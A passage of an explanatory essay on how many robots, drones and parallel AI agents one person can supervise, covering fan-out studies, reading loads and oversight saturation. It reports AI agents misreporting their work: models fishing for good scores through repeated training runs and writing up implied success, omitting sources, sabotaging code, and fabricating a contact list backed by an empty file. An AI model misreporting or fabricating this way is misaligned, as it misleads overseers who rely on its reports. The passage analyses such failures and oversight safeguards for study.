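| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off them | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

In the dense maze, an operator with the best robots left almost 13 of the 18 standing still. Better robots more than tripled fan-out, and removing obstacles helped the planning robots most.

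Olsen and Wood could not see when someone was thinking about a robot, so they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by the number of active robots. They expected the same result for all three robot types because the controls were the same. The differences they found were not statistically significant, which they took as support for the fan-out equation. But by Little's law, the average number of active robots equals the rate of commands multiplied by the average activity time, so the calculated figure is the average time between commands, and the equation would have held whatever people did. The result therefore means that people gave commands at about the same pace, about one every three seconds (assuming the times are in seconds), whether each command kept a robot busy for four seconds or twenty-four.

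The pace at which people could give commands was the limit in the maze. The robots sent no reports, and Olsen and Wood thought that moving the mouse was a minor part of the work. Most of the time went on choosing a robot, working out its situation and planning its next move. When the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll, the interval between commands grew by 25 to 46 per cent, and the number of active planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

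A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can neglect it for longer. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the average number active fell from 4.44 to 1.62, but the fast robots together covered nearly twice as much ground per second as the slow ones.

The task, rather than the operator, can also limit the number of active robots. In early tests all the robots started in one corner, where there was no room for many of them to move. Olsen and Wood then spread them around the edge of the maze, but fan-out still fell towards the end of each race, when few targets remained. The simulated robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

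### Switching between robots

Before an operator can help a robot, he has to recall or work out where it is, what it was doing and what is around it. Olsen and Goodrich think this probably contributes most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. It should also get harder as robots are added, because the operator has been away from each one for longer and has more to choose between.

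The speed test gives some support to the idea that switching among more robots slows people down. People took 3.51 seconds between commands with 4.44 bouncing robots active, and 2.53 seconds with 1.62 active. However, the fast robots may have made people hurry. In the sparser maze, people with nine planning robots active gave commands slightly faster than people with three bouncing ones, the opposite of what we would expect if switching slowed them down. The maze was also a mild test, because all the robots were alike and shared one map. Someone who sees each robot's surroundings only through its own camera has more to work out after every switch, and differences in the robots' abilities make this harder.

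A program can choose which robot the operator should look at next, but this filtering can cause problems. Olsen and Goodrich liken showing each robot in turn to cycling through security cameras on one screen, where a quick intruder may get past while the guard is looking at the wrong picture. If the program instead picks the robot that has made the least progress, it will keep picking one with a broken wheel, even though the best course is to abandon that robot. The operator may also need longer to understand a robot's situation if he doesn't know why the program chose it.

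Crandall (2009) considers neglect time and interaction time valuable measures, but insufficient on their own. For example, they leave out how long a robot that needs help waits before the operator begins to give it.

### Noticing trouble late

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because he hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. If WT is the sum of both waits, fan-out becomes

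FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

In the earlier example, suppose each robot waits half a minute in the queue and another minute before the operator notices it. Fan-out falls from ten to 9/2.5 + 1 = 4.6.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed a preset plan, which the operators changed when threats or targets changed. Most operators also had to order each drone to arm and fire. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, a form of command by negation.

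Drones spent an average of 82 seconds, apparently per session, waiting while an operator dealt with them, 35 seconds waiting their turn, and 264 seconds with a problem the operator hadn't noticed. Typically the operator had forgotten to order an attack and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a threatened area. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

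Including these waits reduced predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display, with the smallest reduction for the most automated one. People whose display forecast busy periods and suggested how to avoid them had particular trouble in that session. They focused so much on smoothing out the future schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing, and Cummings and Mitchell judged that they were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

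Whether queueing time belongs in the formula is debatable, because the operator is busy with another drone during the wait and loses none of his time. In the table of robots that stop and wait, nine robots keep running however long the queue gets. Unnoticed problems did waste his time, because Cummings and Mitchell counted them only when he was doing nothing else. These problems accounted for 88 per cent of the waiting that the new formula adds, so the objection to counting queueing time makes little difference to the result.

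A more serious weakness is that the software inferred inactivity from mouse and control use, so it could count someone silently studying the map as not having noticed a problem. Only three people used each display. Everyone also had exactly four drones, so the study predicted the falls in capacity but did not observe performance getting worse as the number of drones rose.

Still, the experiment fits poorly with the idea that too many messages set the limit. The operators lost far more time to problems they had missed than to queues. An alarm about a drone circling for no reason would add a message but could save minutes. A message alone may not be enough, though. The display already had a window for drone status messages and a chat box in which a simulated superior asked questions.

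In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice a missing drone when they have no commands to give. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones flying together. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to choose its colour from four options and rate their workload. The researchers examined how the number of drones in the previous clip affected the answers.

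When the number of drones changed by two or four, accuracy showed no clear pattern, but workload ratings depended on the direction of the change. People who had just watched a slightly larger group usually rated their workload the same as or higher than when the number had stayed constant, as if some of the earlier strain remained. After changes of eight or more, this effect on workload disappeared, but people were less accurate with a given number of drones if they had just been watching far fewer, and somewhat more accurate if they had been watching far more.

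An operator who can keep track of 16 drones may therefore miss things if a colleague hands over eight of them at once. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually. They also point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, which would leave operators to assign tasks and handle new problems, neither of which the experiment tested.

### One commander and a swarm

American civil rules do not let one person control more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026). In November 2021, during trials for OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, one person at a time commanded a swarm of about a hundred flying and wheeled robots at a mock town at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who helped develop the system, conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that one person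 can.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the position of each robot. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each phase with a signal. For anything outside the plan, he chose a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and a program called the dispatcher could pick suitable robots nearby. The robots then planned their own routes and tried to get round obstacles. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments, as a quarterback does in American football.

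A single order could send out nearly sixty robots, so the interaction time per robot was very short. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for drone fleets, notes that operators of larger fleets must alternate between individual drones and the whole mission. With the dispatcher, the commander avoided much of that switching. But the trials do not show a span of 100 in the military sense, because the dispatcher did some of the work of an intermediate level of command. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground and revived robots that the simulated enemy had disabled.

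To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, neural networks turned these measurements into scores for different kinds of workload. The researchers combined the scores into one figure, with 60 or more meaning overload. They had trained the networks on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload. They did the same for speech on days without recordings.

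The two commanders were in overload for 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1 per cent, spread over eight of the twelve shifts. The number of robots does not explain when this happened. The highest share for a whole shift was 9.5 per cent, with only 26 simulated robots. The next shift also had 26, under the other commander, and none of its estimates reached the threshold. On the day official visitors came, the commander had 91 real robots and later also 30 simulated ones, and the share was 7.7 per cent. It was 16 per cent during the first 35 minutes, when he had to launch everything at once and keep it moving for the audience, and about 5 per cent after the visitors left. Missions, weather and commanders also differed between shifts, so these comparisons cannot rule out an effect of the number of robots.

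The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. It happened while the network linking the robots to the command post kept failing and the commander was trying to get orders through.

Judging by the commanders' explanations, trouble arose when they could no longer ignore individual robots as they normally did. At one stage the dispatcher was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tasks, and a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. Choosing robots one by one left no attention for anything else. Position reports sometimes arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander said, "We were flying blind." Both also mentioned the effort of talking to colleagues, especially one who switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. The robots' own reports were less of a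 problem because the display showed only their most relevant findings.

The figure of 3.1 per cent may understate the overload because it leaves out visual workload, which the researchers could not measure and which one commander thought contributed most to his load. Stress also raises heart rate, so nerves may explain some of the overload on the visitors' day. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week. The main limitation is that nobody compared how much the swarm achieved with 50 robots and with 100. The trials show that a well-practised person can direct about a hundred robots through such a system, but not whether adding the second fifty was worthwhile.

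On the last shift, the two commanders shared 140 real robots and 50 simulated ones, and each took half of the team's area. The researchers measured only one commander, who never reached overload and felt that his work had become easier. The other felt that his work had become harder because he had to tell his partner about plans that might conflict and work out which commander had caused what was happening near the boundary.

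## Parallel AI agents: how much they write and how much a person can read

The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell could work mainly from positions on a map, whereas AI agents produce mostly text. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with tools, such as programs that search files or run tests, and returns to a person for instructions, approval or review. Someone who asks an agent to fix a fault in a payment system may receive four kinds of message. The agent keeps a running log of the files it opens and the commands it runs. It asks a question if the instructions leave something open, such as whether old cards must still work. It requests permission before a step it isn't allowed to take alone, such as deleting part of a database. When it finishes, it hands over the changed code with a summary of what it did.

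People who run several agents get all of this from each one. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly do so. Eight usually ran three coding agents at once, and most ran between two and four. They typically started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. One developer who ran five or six was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent. Like the operators who left drones circling, the developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer. They also forgot which window belonged to which task.

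*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often coding agents return to a person, across 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. After an instruction, an agent used tools about 11 times and worked for 4.3 minutes on average, though half of the instructions took less than 38 seconds. Few of these tool calls can have waited for someone's approval. In Codex, nine out of ten took at most a quarter of a second longer than the tool itself needed to run, which is too short for anyone to read and approve a request.

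Agents therefore send fewer requests than they take steps, but they can give the person a lot of text each time they report back. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction produced 2,400 words on average, which would take ten minutes to read at the average speed for non-fiction. A typical session had about four instructions, so its full text would take around 40 minutes. People who knew the subject well got more work and more text from each instruction. Experts' instructions typically produced 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices.

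### A week of output at Anthropic

The largest published figures come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that this figure excludes agents that run entirely by themselves. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research departments. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the main limit on what agents produce.

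They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary, gives the results for four groups of staff. The last two columns of the table are derived from these results.

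| Group | Hours to read a week's output | Words | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6,360,000 | 2.4% |

An engineer's agents write 6.36 million words a week, as much as about 70 novels of 90,000 words each. Someone who read for ten hours a week would get through one word in 42. Skimming all of it at 1,000 words a minute, beyond which readers lose most of the meaning, would still take 106 hours. Reading it at the speed of the American students who looked for a wrong word in each paragraph would take roughly 700 to 800 hours.

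However, most of this text was probably never meant for the engineer. It can include commands to tools, drafts that the agent later replaced and notes on its own progress. A battalion commander doesn't listen to everything his company commanders tell their platoons, and even five companies would overload him if he tried. The 424 hours cover everything the agents write, but span of control depends on the reports that a person must take in.

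If an agent condensed the 2,400 words from an average instruction into a 100-word summary, the engineer's 424 hours of reading would shrink to under 18. That is possible, though it would take up 44 per cent of a 40-hour week before the engineer had decided anything. The estimate also assumes that the summaries are accurate and leave out nothing important, which an engineer who reads only the summaries cannot check.

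The study describes a company with unusual habits and a commercial interest in the subject. One employee spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for everything, so its staff probably run more agents than most people would. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before a possible stock market listing. A company that sells agents may well prefer to describe human attention as the limit, rather than the agents' mistakes. This casts more doubt on the interpretation than on the reading times, which are simple conversions of token counts. However, the reading times are averages, which a few people with very many agents could push up.

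The reading burden also falls on people who run no agents. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Some interviewees described "Claude grenades", according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. In one case, a heavy user of AI sent the IT team seven pages of generated instructions. Sending such a text takes seconds, but a colleague may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants. Simon's point that the burden of information falls mostly on its recipients is especially true here, because the sender no longer spends time writing. In the load formula, these texts count toward u0, the load from outside.

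### Writing speed and reading speed

Long and colleagues compare the median writing speeds of two coding agents, 33.9 tokens per second for Codex and 46.8 for Claude Code, with an adult's reading speed of 5.3. The reading speed is Brysbaert's 238 words per minute, converted at 0.75 words per token. The writing speeds come from Zhu and colleagues, who measured them to help engineers design the computers that run the models. Zhu's team divided the tokens in each step by the time from the last input to the last output, so that time includes the pause before the model starts to write.

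At these speeds, an agent writing continuously for an hour would produce between 6.4 and 8.8 hours of reading. A supervisor who had to read everything could keep up with only a ninth to a sixth of one agent's output, and a second agent would make the backlog grow faster.

Real agents write less than this because they spend about 60 per cent of their working time waiting for tools, such as a set of tests, to finish. Zhu and colleagues' agents produced 187 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, or about 19 a second, which is still 3.5 times reading speed. These counts include reasoning that the products keep hidden, which made up 41 per cent of Codex's output. If the share was similar for Claude Code, the agents wrote about 11 readable tokens a second, twice what a person can read.

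Program code also differs from prose. Long and colleagues cite a blogger's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person who concentrates reads 20 to 40. This informal estimate gives a similar ratio of writing speed to reading speed, between 3.5 and 10. Reading speed doesn't measure whether the reader would notice a fault.

The comparison matters less if the agent stops after each instruction and waits. The reader can then spend as long as he likes on what the agent wrote in four minutes, though the work slows to his pace. Reading at 5.3 tokens a second, the 43 developers would have needed about 228 hours each, or six or seven hours a week on average, to read everything their agents wrote over roughly eight months, including hidden reasoning. That would have been tedious but possible. The average engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need around 65 times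 as long. The gap between two equally busy people would be smaller, because the developers' weekly average includes light users and weeks when people may have used no agent. Still, the 65-fold gap suggests that how many agents someone runs, and for how long, matters far more than how fast one agent writes.

The developers probably didn't read everything the agents wrote. For the median instruction, the agent spent 29 seconds writing, which at the measured speeds comes to between 700 and 1,000 words. Half of the pauses in which an agent waited for its user lasted less than 1.4 minutes, the time it takes to read about 330 words, and users also had to think and type during the pause. Some of the text was hidden from users, and they may have read some of the rest while the agent was still working, but many evidently read selectively before replying.

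### What the waiting means

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Overload can produce such a figure. The operator in the earlier robot example could keep at most nine robots running, so with 45 robots, each would stand idle 80 per cent of the time on average.

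But an agent can sit idle while its user does something else. If employees spent all the waiting time on the waiting agent, each agent would need four minutes of attention for every minute of work, and the fan-out formula would give 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 agents per person. That is inconsistent with the other main finding, of six hours of agent work for each employee hour. Those six hours would come with 24 hours of waiting, and the employee can have spent at most one of those 24 hours on the agents. Even if the six hours already include the waiting, 4.8 of them are waiting, and the employee can account for only one. So if both figures describe the same sessions, more than three-quarters of the waiting took place while the employee was doing something else.

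An agent may be waiting because its user is busy with another agent, which would mean a queue and perhaps overload, or because the user is in a meeting, at lunch or asleep. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that a measure based on elapsed time counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. This effect alone could nearly account for the reported waiting time. Suppose someone leaves a session open all week, answers instantly during 40 working hours, and has an agent that finishes soon after he leaves each day. The agent then waits for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76 per cent of the time, although its user is never overloaded.

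Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for people made up 92.3 per cent of session time. Much of this came from long absences, since the share fell to 64.3 per cent when they capped each pause at one hour. The mean pause was 47 minutes and the median was 1.4 minutes, because a few sessions stayed open for days.

The estimated fan-out also depends on which pauses are counted. If people needed only 1.4 minutes of attention after each 4.3 minutes of work, one person could keep about four agents busy, close to the two to four that most of the developers in Long and colleagues' study ran. The estimate of four is rough because it combines a median with an average. If people spent every pause attending to the agent, with each pause capped at an hour, the estimate is 1.6. It is unclear which estimate is closer, because the session logs record when an agent stopped but not what its user was doing.

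Agents wait even when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which one agent managed others that built features for a phone app. The model was working for only 26 per cent of the 14.6 hours. The run also included tests, app builds and pauses until the managing agent sent its next message. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. One night on one developer's computer is limited evidence, but it shows that replacing the human supervisor with another agent doesn't necessarily keep agents busy.

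Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting software agent writes nothing, so it costs much less than a drone that circles while it waits. A long wait can still add some cost, because the model must reprocess the whole conversation at each step and its provider keeps a processed copy to make this cheaper. After a long pause the provider may have discarded the copy, and processing the text again costs about ten times as much per token as reusing the copy. A user can avoid this by answering sooner or starting a new session.

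A better test of overload is to add agents and see whether useful output stops rising, as Olsen and Goodrich proposed for robots. Nobody at Anthropic ran that experiment, but Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new tools. They also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose considerably, and agents' code was no more likely than people's code to be deleted or reversed later. As the researchers acknowledge, the timing of adoption was not random. Faults that nobody has noticed also do not lead to reversals. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that the typical engineer had reached the point where adding agents no longer raises useful output.

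*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey in which 31 per cent of technical staff who used agents felt a higher mental load because of them, while 51 per cent felt a lower one. About half of those who described how they lost time mentioned wrong or poor output, including output that looked right at first. These answers don't support the idea that most users of agents are overloaded, though some may well be. The survey did not separate people with one agent from people with ten.

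People are spending more time managing agents, however. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10 to 22 per cent, and was 29 per cent in infrastructure teams. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Many described actively supervising the agent and checking its output, which takes more time than reading a final summary.

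### Requests that all sound urgent

One employee told Wilmers and colleagues that working with parallel agents felt like having an army of Claudes that all wanted attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children, one of whom announces, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency", in the same tone as another who is bleeding from a cut finger.

The engineer complains that agents' requests have no reliable precedence markings. A person with eight agents, each sending six one-minute requests an hour, is as busy as the earlier commander with eight subordinates. Without reliable markings, urgent requests wait four minutes on average, like all the others, while urgent reports to that commander waited one minute.

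He could look through the waiting requests to find the serious one, but that takes time too. If ten are waiting and he needs 30 seconds to understand each, he finds it after 2 minutes 45 seconds on average. He will also have interrupted himself several times for minor requests, such as what to name a file.

Agents seem to misjudge urgency because they lack information, whereas soldiers who overstate it usually want a helicopter sooner. Each agent works on its own task and may have no information about the other seven, or about what its user is trying to finish before noon. Hochstein connects this with a paper that Gary Klein, David Woods and others wrote more than twenty years ago, which listed what a machine would need to work as a member of a team. One requirement is a model of what the people around it believe and intend, which the machine must keep up to date by observing them. An agent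 without such a model can't judge whether its question is worth an interruption.

An agent that cannot continue without an answer is right that its task has stopped, but the user needs to know what happens if the answer comes an hour later. A precedence system for agents could therefore define its levels by the cost of delay. The military names would fit, for example:

| Level | Situation | Example |
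|---|---|---|
| Routine | The agent can carry on meanwhile | It asks what to call a new file |
| Priority | The agent has stopped, but nothing gets worse | It needs to know which of two designs to build |
| Immediate | Waste builds up until someone answers | A faulty test run is using up paid computing time |
| Flash | Lasting damage is under way | A program is overwriting customers' records |

Such definitions would work for the juice box, because an agent can usually tell whether it can continue. They would work less well for the cut finger. For example, an agent that has mistaken the only copy of a customer database for test data would mark the deletion request as routine, and a user who sorts by precedence would read that request last.

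## Checking and steering AI agents when reports are cut down

A dashboard that shows which agent needs attention can save the user from reading most of what the agents write. Long and colleagues built one, called ParallelPilot, after the interviews with developers, who most often ran three agents at once.

Those developers already had ways to limit the load. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that no two agents changed the same files, much as a commander might give companies separate valleys. One found that when tasks overlapped, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Seven kept text files of what each agent had decided and done, and one developer read such files instead of the code.

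ParallelPilot automates much of this. Before the agents start, a planner looks for tasks that would change the same file or need another task's result, and proposes an order. A logger keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length account, and a brief summary. The dashboard has a card for each task, and the card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

In August 2026, 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot. Each worked in two sessions of up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one without, using GitHub's Copilot coding assistant in both. Each session had six tickets, or small requested changes, for a different app. Long and colleagues varied whether developers used ParallelPilot first or second, and which app they used it on. The table gives averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

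| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Minutes spent | 16.33 | 13.76 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
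| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trust in the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The developers completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. Their peak number of agents rose by only 41 per cent, so extra agents probably explain just part of the gain. Less idle time for the agents may explain some of the rest. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment lost more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to queues, and a blinking card makes such problems hard to miss. But the planner also prevented conflicts between agents, and the trial tested all the parts together, so their effects can't be separated.

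The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. A trial with 16 people could miss a modest improvement, but these ratings rose much less than the rating for noticing. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

A yellow card shows that an agent has stopped, but a card for a running agent does not show whether it is taking the wrong approach. Some developers also felt they knew less about the work when they used ParallelPilot. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing each time they switched agents, which refreshed their memory. One described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". Another reported being less likely to ask follow-up questions and inspect the work closely.

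The short sessions limit what the trial can show about real projects, where a developer may return to an agent after several days. More importantly, nobody had to review or merge the code, and Long and colleagues did not measure whether developers noticed faults. If the same person also had to spend five minutes reviewing each ticket, the total time per ticket would fall only from 8.7 minutes to 7.2, and the 63 per cent gain would shrink to 20 per cent.

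### Reading a summary and checking the work

Reading a report that work is right does not verify the work. Suppose each agent delivers one result an hour, as either 2,400 words of text (ten minutes' reading) or a 100-word summary (25 seconds). The table shows how many agents a person can direct while staying at or below 60 per cent utilisation. The checking times are assumptions.

| Time to check each result | Agents, if he reads everything | Agents, if he reads summaries |
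|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 86 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 6 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 2 |

Summaries let him direct 86 agents only if he accepts every result without checking it. If each result takes 15 minutes to check, he can direct two, and shortening the summaries further would not let him add a third. Checking may also take longer when he has read only the summary, because the full text would have shown him where to look.

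A test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), shows how a summary can mislead. The group asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training AI models, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, and Fable's method did not improve performance, but both models' write-ups implied success.

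Nearly identical training runs get different scores by chance. Both models repeated runs until some scored well, and transcripts of their work show they recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average.

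Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups were misleading but not directly untrue, so a careful reader could not have found the problem from the text alone. The reader would have had to check the number of runs in the logs, which the write-up was meant to replace. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher but did not mention that it had based its method on existing work.

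A test with one research problem cannot show how often agents' reports mislead. An agent that fails at a hard problem also has more to leave out than one that fixes a routine fault. Including a line for the number of runs in each report would help, but an agent could fill it in wrongly, so a separate program that counts the runs would be safer.

### Approval fatigue and oversight saturation

Requests for permission are usually short, but a person still has to judge each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

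Approval fatigue can occur without overload. A person may have several minutes for each request, but if the last 200 were harmless, he will probably expect the next one to be harmless too. The load formula would show low utilisation even after he had stopped reading carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared he is when he has to step in. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. It makes it plausible that people who supervise agents lose skill, but how fast that happens is still unclear.

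A clear warning may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by an agent. Even when a monitoring program gave an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The warnings had reached them and were short enough to read, so neither the channel nor reading speed was the limit.

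One remedy is to ask people less often. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, recommends escalation policies, which are rules for when an agent should stop and ask. These rules weigh the burden of an interruption against the risk of going ahead. Such a policy fails if the agent misjudges the risk, as in the earlier customer database example. Foster therefore also recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent. For example, a small program could block every deletion unless a backup exists, whatever the agent has concluded about the data. The user then gets fewer requests without relying on the agent's judgement.

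*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow. It warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

The load formula helps explain why. In the earlier example, eight agents' one-minute requests kept a reviewer busy for 48 minutes an hour. With 16 agents, proper review would take 96 minutes an hour, so the formula predicts a growing backlog. But if the reviewer spends only 30 seconds on each request, the work still takes 48 minutes. No backlog builds up and every agent gets an answer, but each request gets only half the review time it needs.

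A manager who looks only at the queue would therefore conclude that 16 agents are manageable. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long they spend on each request and how often they overrule an agent. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

They also recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This tests attention more directly than timing does, since a slow reviewer may be distracted. Planting one error for every 20 real requests gives the reviewer 5 per cent more to read. However, the method tests only for kinds of error that someone has thought of, and it needs a safeguard to stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

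### Orchestrators and reviewing agents

A user can also have agents filter other agents' reports. An orchestrator agent assigns work to others and reports to the person on their behalf, like an intermediate commander. A reviewing agent checks finished work before a person sees it, like a staff officer who checks a plan before it goes to the general. These agents have an advantage over human filters because they can read far more text. For example, an agent could read everything that an Anthropic engineer's agents write in a week and count repeated training runs.

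Duthu (2026), in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, describes such an arrangement at Mergify, a company that sells tools for merging code. When an agent finishes a change, Duthu has other agents review it before he passes it to a colleague. One uses a different model from the agent that wrote the code, and others start without that agent's conversation so that they don't inherit its assumptions. A person still reviews every change at the end. Duthu says he cannot yet prove that the reviewing agents catch what a careful person would.

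As with two staff officers, a second reviewer adds less if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Suppose 100 changes contain ten faults, and a reviewing agent misses 20 per cent of the faults, so two get through. A second agent that also misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, would reduce this to 0.4 on average. But if the second agent misses 70 per cent of the faults that the first one missed, 1.4 get through. Agents that use the same model, or rely on the same mistaken description of the task, may well be closer to the 70 per cent case.

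Reid and colleagues describe a shared error in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models from several companies work together with their own computers and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising an event, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of saying that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, and each agent spent more than eight hours searching, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

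An orchestrator collecting status reports from these agents would have received several that agreed but were all wrong. The error spread even though the agents used models from different companies. A label on the file showing who had created it, and from what source, would have let a person or a program trace the agreement back to a single invention.

An orchestrator's summary also involves uncertainty absorption, since the user receives its conclusion without the evidence. Checking that conclusion can be harder than checking one agent's work, because the reasoning is spread across several agents' logs and the messages between them. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers can manage this by giving them a sample of finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened.

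Reviewing agents can also make it harder for users to keep track of their own work. Duthu often found the session he needed buried under the sessions he had started to review it. He once lost hours looking for a session from three days earlier so that he could have it fix some tests. Naming his sessions and pinning the important ones to the top of the list made them easier to find.

### Work that a program can check

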